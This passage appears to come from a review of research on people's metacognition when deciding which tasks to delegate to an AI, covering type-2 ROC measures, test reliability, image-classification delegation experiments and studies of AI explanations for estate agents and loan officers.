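Leaving out the delegated files lowers the area because Dana was both less confident and more often wrong on them, which is most of the evidence that she knows what she doesn't know. If she kept only the files she rates 4, her remaining ratings would all be the same and her area would be 0.5. A colleague with identical ratings who delegated 35 files at random would still score about 0.74 on the rest. A study that scores only kept files can therefore find that people who delegate sensibly have worse metaknowledge than people who delegate at random.

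Scoring the AI's answers as Dana's makes her doubts look misplaced, because the AI gets most of the doubtful files right. Counting those files as errors instead makes all her doubts look justified.

Koriat and Goldsmith had students answer every question before they could leave any blank, while Higham asked for a best guess on each question left blank. When the guess comes second, people may not try hard on an item they have already given up. If so, they make extra errors where their confidence is low, which inflates the area under the type-2 ROC curve. A study can reduce this by announcing that a random tenth of the delegated files will be returned and that the person's own answers will count on those. This gives people a reason to try without changing which files they should delegate, because they should still keep a file exactly when they are more likely than the AI to be right on it.

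### Confidence before the answer

An officer often decides to delegate before she has worked out an answer, whereas laboratory confidence ratings usually come afterwards. *Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016) compared the two. In 200 displays, 39 people judged which of two circles contained more dots, at a difficulty set for each person and held constant. They rated their confidence after every answer and, before every fifth display, predicted how likely they were to get it right. The area under the type-2 ROC curve for these predictions was indistinguishable from 0.5, and significantly lower than the area for ratings given afterwards.

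In *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, Otomo and Kawachi (2026) found much the same with 26 people who searched six striped patches for the one with higher contrast. The area for predictions did not differ significantly from 0.5, whether people predicted one trial or the next five.

Despite these results, Dana's confidence before she answers may still be informative, because she can see the file. In both experiments, people made their predictions before seeing the display, and the difficulty hardly varied, so they had little to go on except how alert they felt.

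The anagram experiment in *But I Was So Sure!* (2016) is closer to Dana's situation. People decided whether a suggested word solved an anagram, and some rated their confidence after seeing the word but before deciding. According to Fleming and colleagues, ratings given after the decision were more accurate than these, even though people had seen the word in both cases. People may learn something from answering, such as how easily the answer came. Confidence recorded after Dana answers may therefore reflect knowledge she doesn't yet have when she decides whether to delegate. A study should ask for her confidence after she has seen the file but before she answers.

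Earlier items also influence people's predictions. In the dots task, predictions followed people's confidence on the last few displays more closely than whether they had been right. *Similar history biases for distinct prospective decisions of self-performance*, a 2020 study, describes this influence for more than one kind of prediction. Showing each person the files in a different random order keeps a run of easy files from affecting everyone's rating of the same later file. Asking for only one rating per file is also safer, because the first can anchor the second. Fleming and colleagues discarded the ratings people gave after answering if those people had just made a prediction about the same display.

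### How many files?

With 100 files, Dana's area of 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.05, so her true value could plausibly be between 0.64 and 0.84. If the true areas of her bank's officers also have a standard deviation of 0.05, half the variance in their scores is real and half is chance. If the officers took the test twice, their two sets of scores would correlate at only about 0.5, and their ranking would change a good deal. However, the average for a group of 50 officers would have a standard error of only 0.01, which is precise enough to compare departments.

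Reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same people. Rahnev estimated it by comparing odd-numbered with even-numbered items and by comparing different days. He also measured precision by making 2% of a person's ratings less accurate and dividing the resulting drop in the measure by its ordinary fluctuation between sets of items.

| Items | Drop, in standard deviations (average of 17 measures) | Odd against even items (average of 17 measures) | M-ratio on different days | Difference in average confidence on different days |
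|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

The reliability of 0.86 for 100 items looks too high. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, doubling the items should raise a reliability of 0.42 to about 0.60. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also reports lower values for the M-ratio when it compares two halves of the same person's data: at most 0.6 with fewer than 400 items, about 0.7 with 400 to 600, and 0.85 with 600 to 800. Below 400 items, a person's ratio in one half was on average no closer to their own ratio in the other half than to the group's average. Rahnev suggests that these values are lower because many of the experiments mixed several conditions.

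The figures for different days come from a single data set, in which 70 people judged on six days whether a display contained more Xs or Os. Even with 400 items, no measure that corrects for skill reached a reliability of 0.5. Uncorrected measures, including the area, were more stable, but perhaps only because skill is stable (the reliability of d' was 0.84). Their dependence on skill is less of a drawback in a study of delegation that includes skill as a separate predictor.

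Low reliability can also hide a real relationship. Suppose people's M-ratios truly correlate at 0.5 with their success in delegating, and a study measures that success perfectly. With the reliabilities in the table, the observed correlation would be about 0.24 if the M-ratio were measured with 100 items and 0.32 with 400. A weak correlation may therefore result from using too few items.

Rahnev recommends at least 100 items per person when a study compares the same people under different conditions, and ideally 400 when it compares individuals. Reliability also depends on how difficult the items are. In the simulations in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, 400 to 600 items gave the M-ratio a reliability of about 0.4 when people were right 60% of the time and 0.8 when they were right 80%. Across real experiments, the M-ratio was also more reliable when people gave their answer and confidence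 in a single response (0.83) than when they rated their confidence afterwards (0.51). That comparison doesn't show how reliable the ratings are when people give them before answering.

Rahnev's data all come from perception. Basu and Srinivasan (2026), in *Measurement of metacognition of emotional dimensions*, studied how well people judge their own ratings of the feelings that pictures evoke. They counted a rating as correct if its distance from a norm was within a range typical of that person, which made about half of each person's ratings correct. An area computed this way from a 101-point scale was more stable across sessions than a measure based on two-choice answers. The method could be adapted to house valuations, but it would hide differences in accuracy between valuers.

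### People without a score

The area under the type-2 ROC curve can be calculated only for people with at least one right and one wrong answer. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 303 of the 704 people got all six fraction problems right or all six wrong, so they had no score. If everyone had had the same chance of solving each problem, fewer than one in ten would have lacked a score. The actual share was much higher because many people either knew how to work with fractions or didn't, so the 401 people with scores were not typical of the whole sample.

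Their scores were also noisy, with standard deviations between 0.27 and 0.30 in the five groups. If everyone had a true area of 0.74, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 on six items, so the observed spread is little evidence that people differed. The groups' areas did not differ significantly, but with 74 to 90 scored people in each group, the study would have missed a true difference of 0.05 between two groups about four times in five. The share of people without a score also varied, from 35% in the group with only the reward scheme to 46% in the group with only the AI, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the scored people in different groups are comparable.

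Longer tests mostly solve the problem of perfect scores. Someone who is right 90% of the time has a 53% chance of getting every item right on a six-item test, 12% on 20 items and 0.5% on 50.

Researchers sometimes also exclude people whose ratings hardly vary, as Fleming and colleagues did with eight of their 47 participants. In a study of delegation, excluding people like officer C would make the group look better at spotting its errors than it is.

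### Pooling people and averaging files

Combining everyone's answers into one curve is not a reliable way to make up for short tests, because differences between people can change the area. Suppose one officer gets 90 of 100 files right and is sure about all of them, while another gets 50 of 100 right and is unsure about all of them. Each has an area of 0.5. Together they have an area of 0.74, because a sure answer is more likely to come from the better officer. The arithmetic is the same as for Omar's plain and murky files. Pooling can also lower the area if people are equally accurate but use different parts of the confidence scale.

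Otomo and Kawachi separated differences between people from differences between one person's trials. People with higher average predictions were more accurate, with the odds of a right answer 1.30 times as high for each standard deviation of confidence. But when a person's prediction for a trial was above their own average, the odds were only 1.08 times as high, which was not statistically significant. Pooling all the trials would have suggested that people could tell which ones they would get right. Computing the area under the type-2 ROC curve for each person, then averaging the areas, avoids this problem.

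Mixing easy and hard files also raises the area, so Rahnev advises using a single level of difficulty where possible. Real stacks of files are mixed, however, so a delegation study should report the area for the whole stack and separate areas for easier and harder files. Everyone should also get the same files, because a staircase can inflate some people's scores more than others'. *Measuring metacognitive performance* gives the example of patients whose concentration fluctuates more than healthy people's, so the staircase gives them a wider mix of difficulty.

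Averaging by file also loses information, in this case about whether each officer can tell when she is right. Suppose a researcher correlates the average confidence in each file with the share of officers who got it right. If each officer has a specialty, such as farms or shops, and is sure exactly when she is right, every officer has an area of 1. But if 70% of officers are right and sure on each file, the averages are the same for every file and show no relationship. A group of officers like Omar, on the other hand, would produce a near-perfect correlation, although none of them could pick out their own errors among the murky files. A manager could route files by average difficulty without asking anyone, but only the officer can contribute knowledge of how she in particular will do. A researcher can test for this knowledge by checking whether her rating predicts her own correctness better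 than her colleagues' ratings of the same file do.

### Paying for honest ratings

People have little reason to think carefully about a rating that has no consequences. Fleming and colleagues therefore paid for ratings. After each one, a computer drew a number from 1 to 100. If the rating was above that number, the person won a point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer. If it was below, the person played a lottery instead, with the drawn number as the percentage chance of winning a point rather than losing one. For someone who states a probability p and has a true chance s of being right, the expected reward is

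2ps − p²

which is highest when p equals s.

This rule is a form of delegation in which the lottery's chance of winning varies from item to item. Someone who states 70% chooses to be paid according to her own answer if that chance is below 70%, and according to the lottery if it is higher. A researcher could replace the lottery with AIs of various stated accuracies and learn how accurate an AI must be before the person delegates each file to it. People's feelings about AI would then affect the ratings too.

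But the incentive is weak. Someone with a 70% chance of being right earns an average of 0.49 points by reporting 70% and 0.45 by reporting 90%. At the experiment's rate of 15 cents a point, that exaggeration costs less than a cent. Participants remained overconfident before and after answering. *Designing Against Deskilling* notes that Fernandes and colleagues also found no improvement when they paid people for accurate self-assessments. People may have a reason to distort the rating if it decides who answers, and certainty did become inflated when Fügener and colleagues enforced delegation.

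Giving a rating may also change what people do next. Fleming and colleagues suggest that someone who has just predicted success may concentrate harder to make the prediction come true. They did not test this, but they cite a study in which biasing people's confidence with false feedback improved their later performance. In a delegation study, an officer who has just written "55%" beside a file may find it awkward to keep the file rather than delegate it. It is therefore better to measure confidence and delegation on separate files.

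### A minimal protocol

For a task with two possible answers, such as predicting repayment, a study could proceed as follows.

1. Prepare two sets of similar files on which people are right about 70% to 80% of the time. The first set needs at least 100 files for comparing groups and 400 for ranking individuals. If a realistic file takes five minutes to read, 400 files take more than 33 hours, so most studies with realistic files will have to settle for comparing groups.
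2. Give everyone the same files, in a different random order for each person and without feedback. Half the participants start with the first set and half with the second.
3. In the first set, show each file, ask for the chance of being right (50% to 100%), and then ask for the answer. Record how long the answer takes, since an immediate answer suggests that the person had already decided before giving the rating.
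4. In the second set, state the AI's accuracy and let people keep or delegate each file without rating it. Collect their own answer on every file, and make it count on a random tenth of the delegated ones.
5. Store the AI's answer to every file, so that it is possible to check how far its errors overlap with each person's.
6. Compute each person's area from the first set, overall and separately for easier and harder files, and report how many people have no score. Compute accuracy, H, F and team accuracy from the second set. Because the sets are separate, a lucky guess cannot raise both a person's area and their apparent skill at delegating.

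## Why did people delegate images to an AI so badly?

The claim that people delegate badly because they lack metaknowledge rests largely on Fügener and colleagues' experiments with photographs. The published article, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022), concludes that people "were not able to assess their own capabilities correctly". Most participants gave no answer of their own on the images they delegated, so the published figures provide only an indirect test of this conclusion.

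In August 2018, 449 people joined the experiment through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They all received the same 100 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, and chose among ten categories for each photograph, earning five cents per correct classification. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, a neural network that newer classifiers have long since surpassed. It got 77 of the 100 images right, and people who could delegate knew its accuracy from the start.

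People working alone were right 71.7% of the time. Those with a "delegate" button reached 74.0%, a gain that could be chance and left them 3 points below the AI alone. In a third arrangement, called inversion, the AI delegated to people. Each person classified all 100 images, and the researchers afterwards used the person's answer wherever the AI's score for its best answer was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone. Inversion reached 87.0%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either the person or the AI had it would have reached 89.9%.

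An ideal delegator could therefore have added 18.2 points to what people achieved alone, but the real delegators added 2.3. The AI could have gained 12.9 points by delegating to people, and it gained 10.0. It did nearly as well with weak partners as with strong ones, since only three of the 146 pairs scored below 77%.

Inversion also worked with less sharp photographs. In January 2021, the researchers lowered the resolution of all the images, which cut the AI's accuracy to 54%. People alone got 48% right, while inversion with the best cut-off still reached about 63%. People who could delegate to the AI reached only 51%, and they delegated 7.6% of the images.

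### Teaching people the rule

Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 453 people, to find the cause. They considered three possibilities: people don't know which images they can classify, they can't think of a good rule for delegating, or they don't want to use the AI. Everyone now rated their certainty on each image from 1 (uncertain) to 4 (certain). One group could delegate freely, as before. The researchers advised a second group to keep only the images they rated 4. In a third group, a computer applied that rule, delegating every image rated 1 to 3.

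| Group | People | Images delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to delegate | 150 | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 157 | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 146 | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.048). Neither group with the rule did reliably better than the AI alone. But the advice more than doubled delegation, which suggests that people had no strong objection to the AI. That left the first possibility, that people lacked metaknowledge.

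To test this, the researchers called an image easy if at least 70% of people had classified it correctly without AI in the first experiment, which gave 59 easy images and 41 hard ones. Among the easy images, average certainty rose steeply with accuracy. In the group that delegated freely, the fitted line goes from about 3.0 for an image that 75% of people get right to 3.7 for one that 95% get right. Among the hard images, the line is almost flat, going from 2.8 for an image that 20% get right to 2.9 for one that 65% get right. People also delegated easy images less often the easier they were, but among hard images the delegation rate had no reliable relation to difficulty.

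The flat line appeared in all three groups, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. Fügener and colleagues also found that people delegated an image more often the less certain they were about it on average, and took this as a sign that people acted sensibly on a faulty sense of how hard the images were. This pattern was automatic in the enforced group, because the computer used people's ratings to choose which images to delegate. Their explanation fits these facts well, but the facts may not rule out other explanations.

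### What the flat line can't show

People noticed the difference between hard and easy images. Their average certainty, estimated from the fitted lines, was about 2.8 on the hard images and 3.5 on the easy ones, and the free group delegated about 21% of the hard images and 7% of the easy ones. Any failure of self-knowledge must therefore have occurred among the hard images.

The slope there is also uncertain because it is estimated from 41 images. The true rise in average certainty could be almost half a point between an image that 20% of people get right and one that 65% get right. That would still be much gentler than the rise on the easy images.

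The larger problem is that averages for each image can hide self-knowledge, as averages for each loan file can. Suppose 60% of people classify a photograph of a terrier correctly. Their average certainty is 3.5, and everyone else's is 2.0, so the overall average is 2.9. Only 30% correctly classify a second dog, which looks like a more familiar breed. Their average certainty is 3.6, and the rest, misled by the resemblance, average 2.6, so the overall average is again 2.9. The line through these two images is flat, although for each image the people who are right are at least a point more certain than those who are wrong.

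A flat line can hide self-knowledge, as in this example, only if the images that fool more people also make them surer, which is unusual. If right and wrong answers came with the same typical certainties on every image, average certainty would be higher on the images that more people got right. Some items do fool people while making them surer, such as Koriat and Goldsmith's question about the capital of Australia, and a few wrong labels in the image collection would have the same effect. But nobody has shown that such items were common among these 41 images, so the flat line is still some evidence for the researchers' reading.

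Other figures in the same article are more direct evidence of what people knew. On the images they kept, people in the free group were right 43% of the time when they rated their certainty 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. Blind guessing among ten categories would be right 10% of the time, so even their least certain answers drew on some knowledge. Their certainty ratings also distinguished right answers from wrong ones well above chance. These figures are hard to reconcile with the broad statement that people could not assess their own capabilities.

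The figures are compatible with a narrower failure. Part of the rise from 43% to 87% must come from people being surer on easy images, and part may come from people who classify better being surer in general. People who could only tell hard images from easy ones would produce a similar rise, as Omar did with his plain and murky files. Fügener and colleagues place the failure mainly on hard images, and a table that combines all the images can't rule that out.

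### Delegating too little

A lack of metaknowledge about single images can't explain why people scored below the AI's 77%, because they could have matched it without any metaknowledge by delegating all 100 images. The free groups fell short partly because they delegated so little.

The free group in the second experiment delegated 13.1% of the images, less than half the share that the average person gets wrong. That rate would have limited accuracy even if people had delegated only the images they would have gotten wrong. The 89.9% ceiling implies that the AI was right on about 64% of the images that people missed, so delegating 13.1 of those per 100 images would add about 8 correct answers and raise accuracy to only about 80%.

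The certainty ratings also suggest that people's threshold for keeping an image was too low. They were right on only 68% of the images they rated 3 and kept. The AI was somewhat less than 77% accurate on images people found hard, because it got some of the same images wrong. But it would probably still have been more accurate than people on many of these, and more clearly so on the images they rated 1 or 2.

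Someone could keep too many images instead of delegating them for several reasons. She may wrongly believe she is right on 85% of the images she rated 3, which is a failure of calibration. She may like classifying dogs, or prefer to earn the five cents herself. She may also not have known that the AI was more accurate than she was overall, since nobody in these groups learned their own score during the task. At the end, everyone estimated how many images they had got right, and earned a dollar if they were within five. Comparing those estimates with delegation rates would show whether the people who overrated themselves most were the ones who rarely delegated.

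An earlier version of the work contains evidence that people's choices of which images to delegate were better than random. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 604 people classified 50 images alone and then another 50, with half of the people able to delegate images in the second set. Without feedback, those who could delegate did so for 19% of the second set and scored 5.4 points higher than those who couldn't. Delegating 19% at random would have gained about 1 point, since the AI was only about 6 points more accurate than the people.

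Some of that gain may have come from people who classified images poorly and handed nearly all of them to the AI. A person who gets 40% right alone gains 37 points that way, and she needs to know only that she is bad at the task, not which images she would get wrong. Both kinds of self-knowledge are useful for delegating. These people came close to the AI's accuracy without any instruction.

### Why did enforcement gain so little?

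Enforcing the rule increased delegation by 20 images per person compared with the free group, but added fewer than three correct answers. This suggests that too little delegation was not the whole problem.

Some rough arithmetic narrows down the reasons. The enforced group kept 66.5% of the images and delegated 33.5%, and 77.5% of the final answers were right. If the kept images were right 87% of the time, like the 4s in the free group, the AI can have been right on only about 59% of the delegated ones:

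0.665 × 0.87 + 0.335 × 0.59 ≈ 0.775

If instead the AI was right on its usual 77%, the kept answers must have been right only about 78% of the time.

In the first version, people delegated images that were also very hard for the AI. This has some merit, but 59% accuracy on those images seems too low. The AI was right on about 64% of the images people got wrong and 82% of those they got right, and the delegated images must have been a mix of the two. For the AI to score below 64% on them, the images people doubted would have to be exceptionally hard for the AI as well.

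The second version is true only if a 4 meant less in the enforced group. Fügener and colleagues suspect it did. They noticed that the enforced group reported higher certainty regardless of difficulty, and suggest that people may have claimed a 4 to stop the computer from taking the image.

The free group's results suggest how large the effect was. To reach 74.8% overall, that group must have been right on roughly 75% of the images it kept. The answers it gave with a certainty of 4 were right 87% of the time and its other kept answers perhaps 60%, so the 4s can have made up only about half of all images, compared with two-thirds in the enforced group. Average certainty, calculated from the fitted lines, rose from about 3.2 to 3.5.

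If the enforced group had used the scale as the free group did, the rule would have delegated about half the images. With the AI right on 70% to 75% of those, overall accuracy would have been about 79% to 81%. This estimate depends on several approximations, including that the groups were equally skilled. If the estimate is about right, people's certainty was a good enough basis for delegation to beat the AI alone, and enforcing the rule reduced the gain.

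It would also leave people well short of the 87% that inversion reached, so the threshold can't fully explain the poor delegation either. The AI's scores were more accurate than people's ratings at identifying the images worth delegating.

The group that only received advice had no reason to inflate its ratings, and its certainty closely matched the free group's. If about half of its images were also rated below 4, following the advice would have meant delegating about half, but the group delegated 34%. People seem to have followed the advice only partly, keeping some images they had been advised to delegate, which is a failure of control in Nelson and Narens's sense. The researchers describe these people as following the rule diligently, but they checked this with per-image averages, which can't show how often each person broke the rule.

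### Feedback did not help

In February 2021, Fügener and colleagues tested whether feedback would help people judge which images they could classify. About half of the 289 participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every image. They got 54.4% right and delegated 12.4% of the images, compared with 53.4% and 12.0% for those without feedback, and neither difference was close to significant. The link between certainty and difficulty was no stronger with feedback, and again appeared only on easy images.

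The 604-person experiment had already found the same thing in a less demanding form. Half of its participants saw whether they had been right on each of the first 50 images, but on the second 50 they were neither more accurate nor more willing to delegate.

The 2021 result is difficult to interpret because accuracy was so low, which the researchers attributed to more careless work on Mechanical Turk during the COVID-19 pandemic. In both groups, the median participant delegated one image out of 100. A person who gets 53% of images right would gain 24 percentage points by delegating everything to an AI that gets 77% right, and feedback on both scores should make that fairly obvious after a few dozen images. Someone who still delegates almost nothing may not be paying attention, or may want to do the task herself, so her delegation rate is weak evidence of whether she had learned to recognise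 her errors.

The earlier experiment doesn't have this problem, since its participants got 71% right alone and delegated about a fifth of the images when they could. It is better evidence that simple right-or-wrong feedback doesn't change delegation within an hour. It can't show whether months of feedback would, and the researchers leave open whether long debriefings like those airline pilots get might improve metaknowledge.

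### Later experiments and the missing data

Members of the same team ran the closest follow-ups, which extend the work but don't independently replicate it. In *Exploring User Heterogeneity in Human Delegation Behavior towards AI*, Fuegener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) ran a laboratory version in which people could delegate the last 50 of 100 images. They found four types of delegator, who differed in performance, how much they delegated and how accurately they assessed themselves. An explanation that fits the average participant may therefore fit few individuals.

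Taudien, Fuegener and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of giving people information about the AI. In *Calibrating Users' Mental Models for Delegation to AI*, they assigned 560 people to four groups. One group saw the AI's certainty on each image, one saw whether its answer had been correct, one saw both and one saw neither. The full account, *Enhancing AI Use*, reports that either kind of information alone had no benefit or did harm, while both together led people to delegate more often and more effectively.

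According to the supplement to *Enhancing AI Use*, people without either kind of information delegated 19.5% of images, and people with both delegated about 29%. "Effective" delegations rose from 6.9% to about 9.6% of all images, so they made up about 35% of delegations without the information and 33% with it. If "effective" means that the person would have been wrong and the AI was right, people gained by delegating more, without getting better at choosing which images to delegate.

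Willingness seems to matter too. In the same supplement, people who agreed more with statements such as "I like to be in control over the things happening around me" delegated less. Their odds of delegating were about a quarter lower for each extra point on the seven-point scale. This is a correlation from a questionnaire, but it fits poorly with the idea that people delegate as much as their self-knowledge allows.

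A researcher could settle the matter with each person's own answer and certainty on every image, including the delegated ones, and the AI's answers. They could compute the area under the type-2 curve for each person on the hard images alone. An area near 0.5 would support Fügener and colleagues. If the area were clearly higher, the person's keep-or-delegate choices would show whether they had set the threshold for delegating wrongly or hadn't acted on their certainty at all.

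Some of these data probably exist. People in the 2018 enforced group seem to have classified every image, because the computer decided afterwards whose answer counted, although their ratings were probably inflated. The supplement to *Enhancing AI Use* indicates that people in its main experiment also classified each image before deciding whether to delegate it. That experiment covers 56,000 decisions, and the group that saw no information about the AI's certainty or results faced almost the same choice as the 2018 participants.

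## Do people with better metaknowledge delegate better?

The formula for team accuracy implies that people can gain more from delegating if their confidence better separates their right answers from their wrong ones. But they gain only if they act on that confidence and set a sensible threshold, so the formula can't show whether real people with better metaknowledge delegate better. A direct test would measure each person's area under the type-2 curve, or their M-ratio, and check whether it predicts how well they choose which items to delegate. No published study appears to have done this.

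The closest evidence comes from studies that measured something simpler, such as overconfidence, and from studies of advice and reminders. Two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know* are the most relevant because they involved real delegation and recorded people's own answers on every item.

### Explaining the AI to people

In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents estimated the asking prices of four flats from eight features, such as floor space and year of construction. An estimate counted as correct if it came within 10% of the real asking price. For each flat, agents chose between their own estimate and the AI's, without seeing the AI's estimate or knowing how accurate it usually was. Before this, a randomly chosen group saw charts showing how the AI's estimate changed with each feature when the others stayed the same.

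The second experiment used the same design with 200 finance and insurance workers, who predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans. They saw the details of 25 of the loans before deciding whether to delegate them. After excluding inattentive participants, the researchers analysed data from 152 people.

| | Agents, no explanations | Agents, explanations | Finance workers, no explanations | Finance workers, explanations |
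|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (points) | 43.3 | 29.3 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Items delegated | 41% | 54% | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Result after delegation | average error of €335,000 | average error of €184,000 | 63.2% right | 66.0% right |

All the differences between groups in the table were statistically significant. Overconfidence fell mainly because agents became less confident. Agents without explanations expected to get 54% of their estimates right and got 11%, while those with explanations expected 44% and got 14%. The small rise in accuracy could be due to chance. When people are this overconfident, almost anything that makes them doubt themselves will improve their calibration, even if they learn nothing about which flats they misprice.

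### Better choices or just more delegation?

The AI's average error over all the flats was about €114,000, so both groups of agents would have done better to delegate everything. Someone who always picked the better of the two estimates would have had an average error of €92,000. Compared with delegating everything, knowing perfectly when to keep a flat would therefore have reduced the average error by only about €21,000, much less than agents added by keeping too many.

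Delegating more would have helped the agents even if they had picked the extra flats at random. Without explanations, their average error was €478,000 on the flats they kept, and the AI's was €130,000 on the flats they delegated. If those averages had held, moving another 13% of flats from the agents to the AI would have cut the overall error by about €45,000, less than a third of the actual fall. The rest came from smaller errors on both kept and delegated flats, which suggests that the agents also chose better which flats to delegate.

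The agents might instead have learned from the charts how to price flats. To check this, the researchers made each agent decide whether to delegate one flat before seeing its features. Explanations made no difference to the errors of agents who kept this flat and priced it themselves, so the agents had probably not become better at pricing.

In the same analysis, agents' errors without explanations were about €139,000 larger on flats they had kept after seeing the details than on flats they had kept blind. With explanations, their errors were about €35,000 smaller on the flats they had seen. Explanations may therefore have mostly stopped agents from keeping the wrong flats, leaving their choices only slightly better than blind ones. But agents kept only 77 flats blind, the €139,000 difference was significant only at the 10% level, and a few very expensive flats could strongly affect averages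 in euros.

The loan results allow a similar rough estimate. People in a preliminary study got about 56.5% of the loans right, and the AI got slightly under 70% right. The group without explanations delegated 53.5% of the loans and scored about 63%, the same as if they had delegated that share at random. The group with explanations delegated 59.1% and scored 66%, compared with about 64% for random delegation. This suggests that people chose which loans to delegate no better than chance without explanations, and about two points better than chance with them, though the estimate could easily be off by a point or two. Both groups would have scored higher by delegating every loan.

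### Telling easy loans from hard ones

In the loan experiment, people also rated their confidence about each loan before deciding whether to delegate it. The researchers used these ratings to measure resolution. They called a loan easy if at least 70% of people in the preliminary study had predicted it correctly, and hard otherwise.

| | Accuracy in the preliminary study | Confidence without explanations | Confidence with explanations |
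|---|---|---|---|
| Easy loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Hard loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Gap (points) | 34.3 | 2.3 | 5.2 |

Explanations lowered confidence by 6.5 points on hard loans and 3.6 on easy ones, a statistically significant difference. When people had to judge loans without seeing the details, confidence fell by about the same amount on hard and easy loans, so the larger drop on hard loans seems to come from something people noticed in the details.

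The gap is still small. People were right on only 46% of the hard loans, slightly worse than chance, yet even with explanations they were 61% confident. They also became more underconfident on easy loans. The researchers' claim that explanations improved resolution "at least partially" is fair.

The article's result rests on a gap in average confidence, not on an area under the type-2 curve or an M-ratio, and the gap can't be converted into either without knowing how widely people's ratings varied. Suppose each person's ratings had a standard deviation of 15 points within both the easy and the hard loans, and that their confidence contained no information about their errors beyond the difference between easy and hard loans. The area would then be 0.51 without explanations and 0.53 with them. Even someone who could tell every easy loan from every hard one, but knew nothing else about their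 errors, would have an area of only 0.65.

Classifying loans by how other people did on them can't detect what a person knows about herself in particular, such as a former nurse's knowledge that she judges loans to nurses well. Fügener and colleagues' division of images into easy and hard ones has the same limitation. In the loan study, though, the researchers had each person's own answers and could have computed the area directly.

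Explanations significantly increased delegation and improved results on the hard loans but not on the easy ones. This is consistent with people learning which loans to delegate. However, 70% of the loans were hard, so an effect of the same size would have been easier to detect among them. The article doesn't report whether the effects on hard and easy loans differed significantly.

### Did better calibration cause better delegation?

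The article concludes that better self-knowledge caused the improvement in delegation. This conclusion depends on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. The analysis for the estate agents has three steps.

1. Estimate how explanations changed calibration. Overconfidence fell by 14.1 points.
2. Estimate how explanations changed delegation. After adjusting for characteristics such as age and experience, delegation rose by 20.5 percentage points, more than the 13 points in the raw figures.
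3. Estimate the effect on delegation again, this time including the change in calibration that the first step predicts. The effect of explanations fell to 15.9 points.

On this basis, the researchers estimate that better calibration accounts for about 23% of the rise in delegation (95% confidence interval 8% to 38%) and 38% of the fall in errors on kept flats (21% to 133%). In the loan experiment, they used confidence in each loan instead of calibration, and it accounted for about 104% of the rise in delegation and 57% of the improvement in results. The 104% means that the estimated effect through confidence was slightly larger than the total effect.

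The study's weakness is that the researchers randomly assigned explanations but not calibration. If explanations also changed something else that affects delegation, and that change coincided with lower confidence, its effect can be mistaken for an effect of calibration. For example, explanations raised delegation by 37 percentage points for flats in Munich and 31 for flats in Berlin. The charts showed that location had a strong and variable effect on the AI's prices in these cities. The researchers suggest that agents concluded from this that such flats are hard to price and became less sure of themselves. But an agent could also have concluded that the AI had information about Munich that she lacked. She would then delegate Munich flats because she rated the AI more highly, and she might also report less confidence in herself.

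The researchers found that explanations raised trust in the AI by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Trust accounted for about 31% of the rise in delegation, but not for the improvement in results. Explanations did not significantly change how accurate agents expected the AI to be, and the main findings held when the researchers controlled for this belief. But the difference between the accuracy agents expected of the AI and of themselves grew from about 10 points to 25. If people delegate by comparing the two, this difference matters more than either belief alone.

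According to the article's theory, people delegate because their own ability seems insufficient, whatever they think of the AI, and not mainly because they compare their ability with the AI's. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. People who believed more strongly that the AI would be correct were much more likely to delegate to it, and the estimated effect was more than five times its standard error. The link was strongest in a grammar task and weakest in a task with questions about images, where people delegated a lot anyway.

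The effects of explanations on confidence appeared mostly among people who said that the AI's way of predicting repayment differed from their own. This fits the researchers' account that people doubt themselves when they notice a conflict. But people reported the difference after seeing the explanations, and those who reported one may have been less sure of themselves from the start. The researchers compared them with everyone in the group without explanations, so random assignment does not ensure that the two groups were alike.

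### Reminders instead of an AI

A cleaner test of whether confidence affects delegation is to change people's confidence without telling them anything about the AI. Psychologists have done something similar in studies of cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid, such as a shopping list or an alarm, to reduce mental work.

*A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019) reports four experiments in which people learned word pairs and could save some of them on a computer. In the memory test, they could use the saved pairs on only half the trials. People tended to save the hardest pairs, and using the saved pairs improved their scores. Saving the hardest pairs is sensible, but a person could do it by noticing that some words are hard for everyone.

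Other studies link reminders to confidence more directly. In *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, Boldt and Gilbert (2019) gave people a computer task that required remembering to do things later. The less confident people were in their memory, the more they used reminders, whether or not the researchers had taught them how to set reminders. According to *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*, which reviews this work, the link remains after researchers account for people's actual memory. It holds both for people who are generally less confident and when a harder task lowers someone's confidence.

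If two people remember equally well but one sets more reminders because she is less confident, her extra reminders don't show that she knows better which things she will forget. She may be setting more than she needs.

Some experiments measure whether people use reminders too often or too rarely by awarding fewer points when they use one. If remembering something unaided earns 10 points and using a reminder that never fails earns 7, people should rely on memory only when their chance of remembering is above 70%. The same rule applies to delegating to an AI that is right 70% of the time. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, used a choice of this kind and found that five practice trials that included predicting one's own performance brought people's choices closer to the best strategy. They note that earlier attempts had mixed results.

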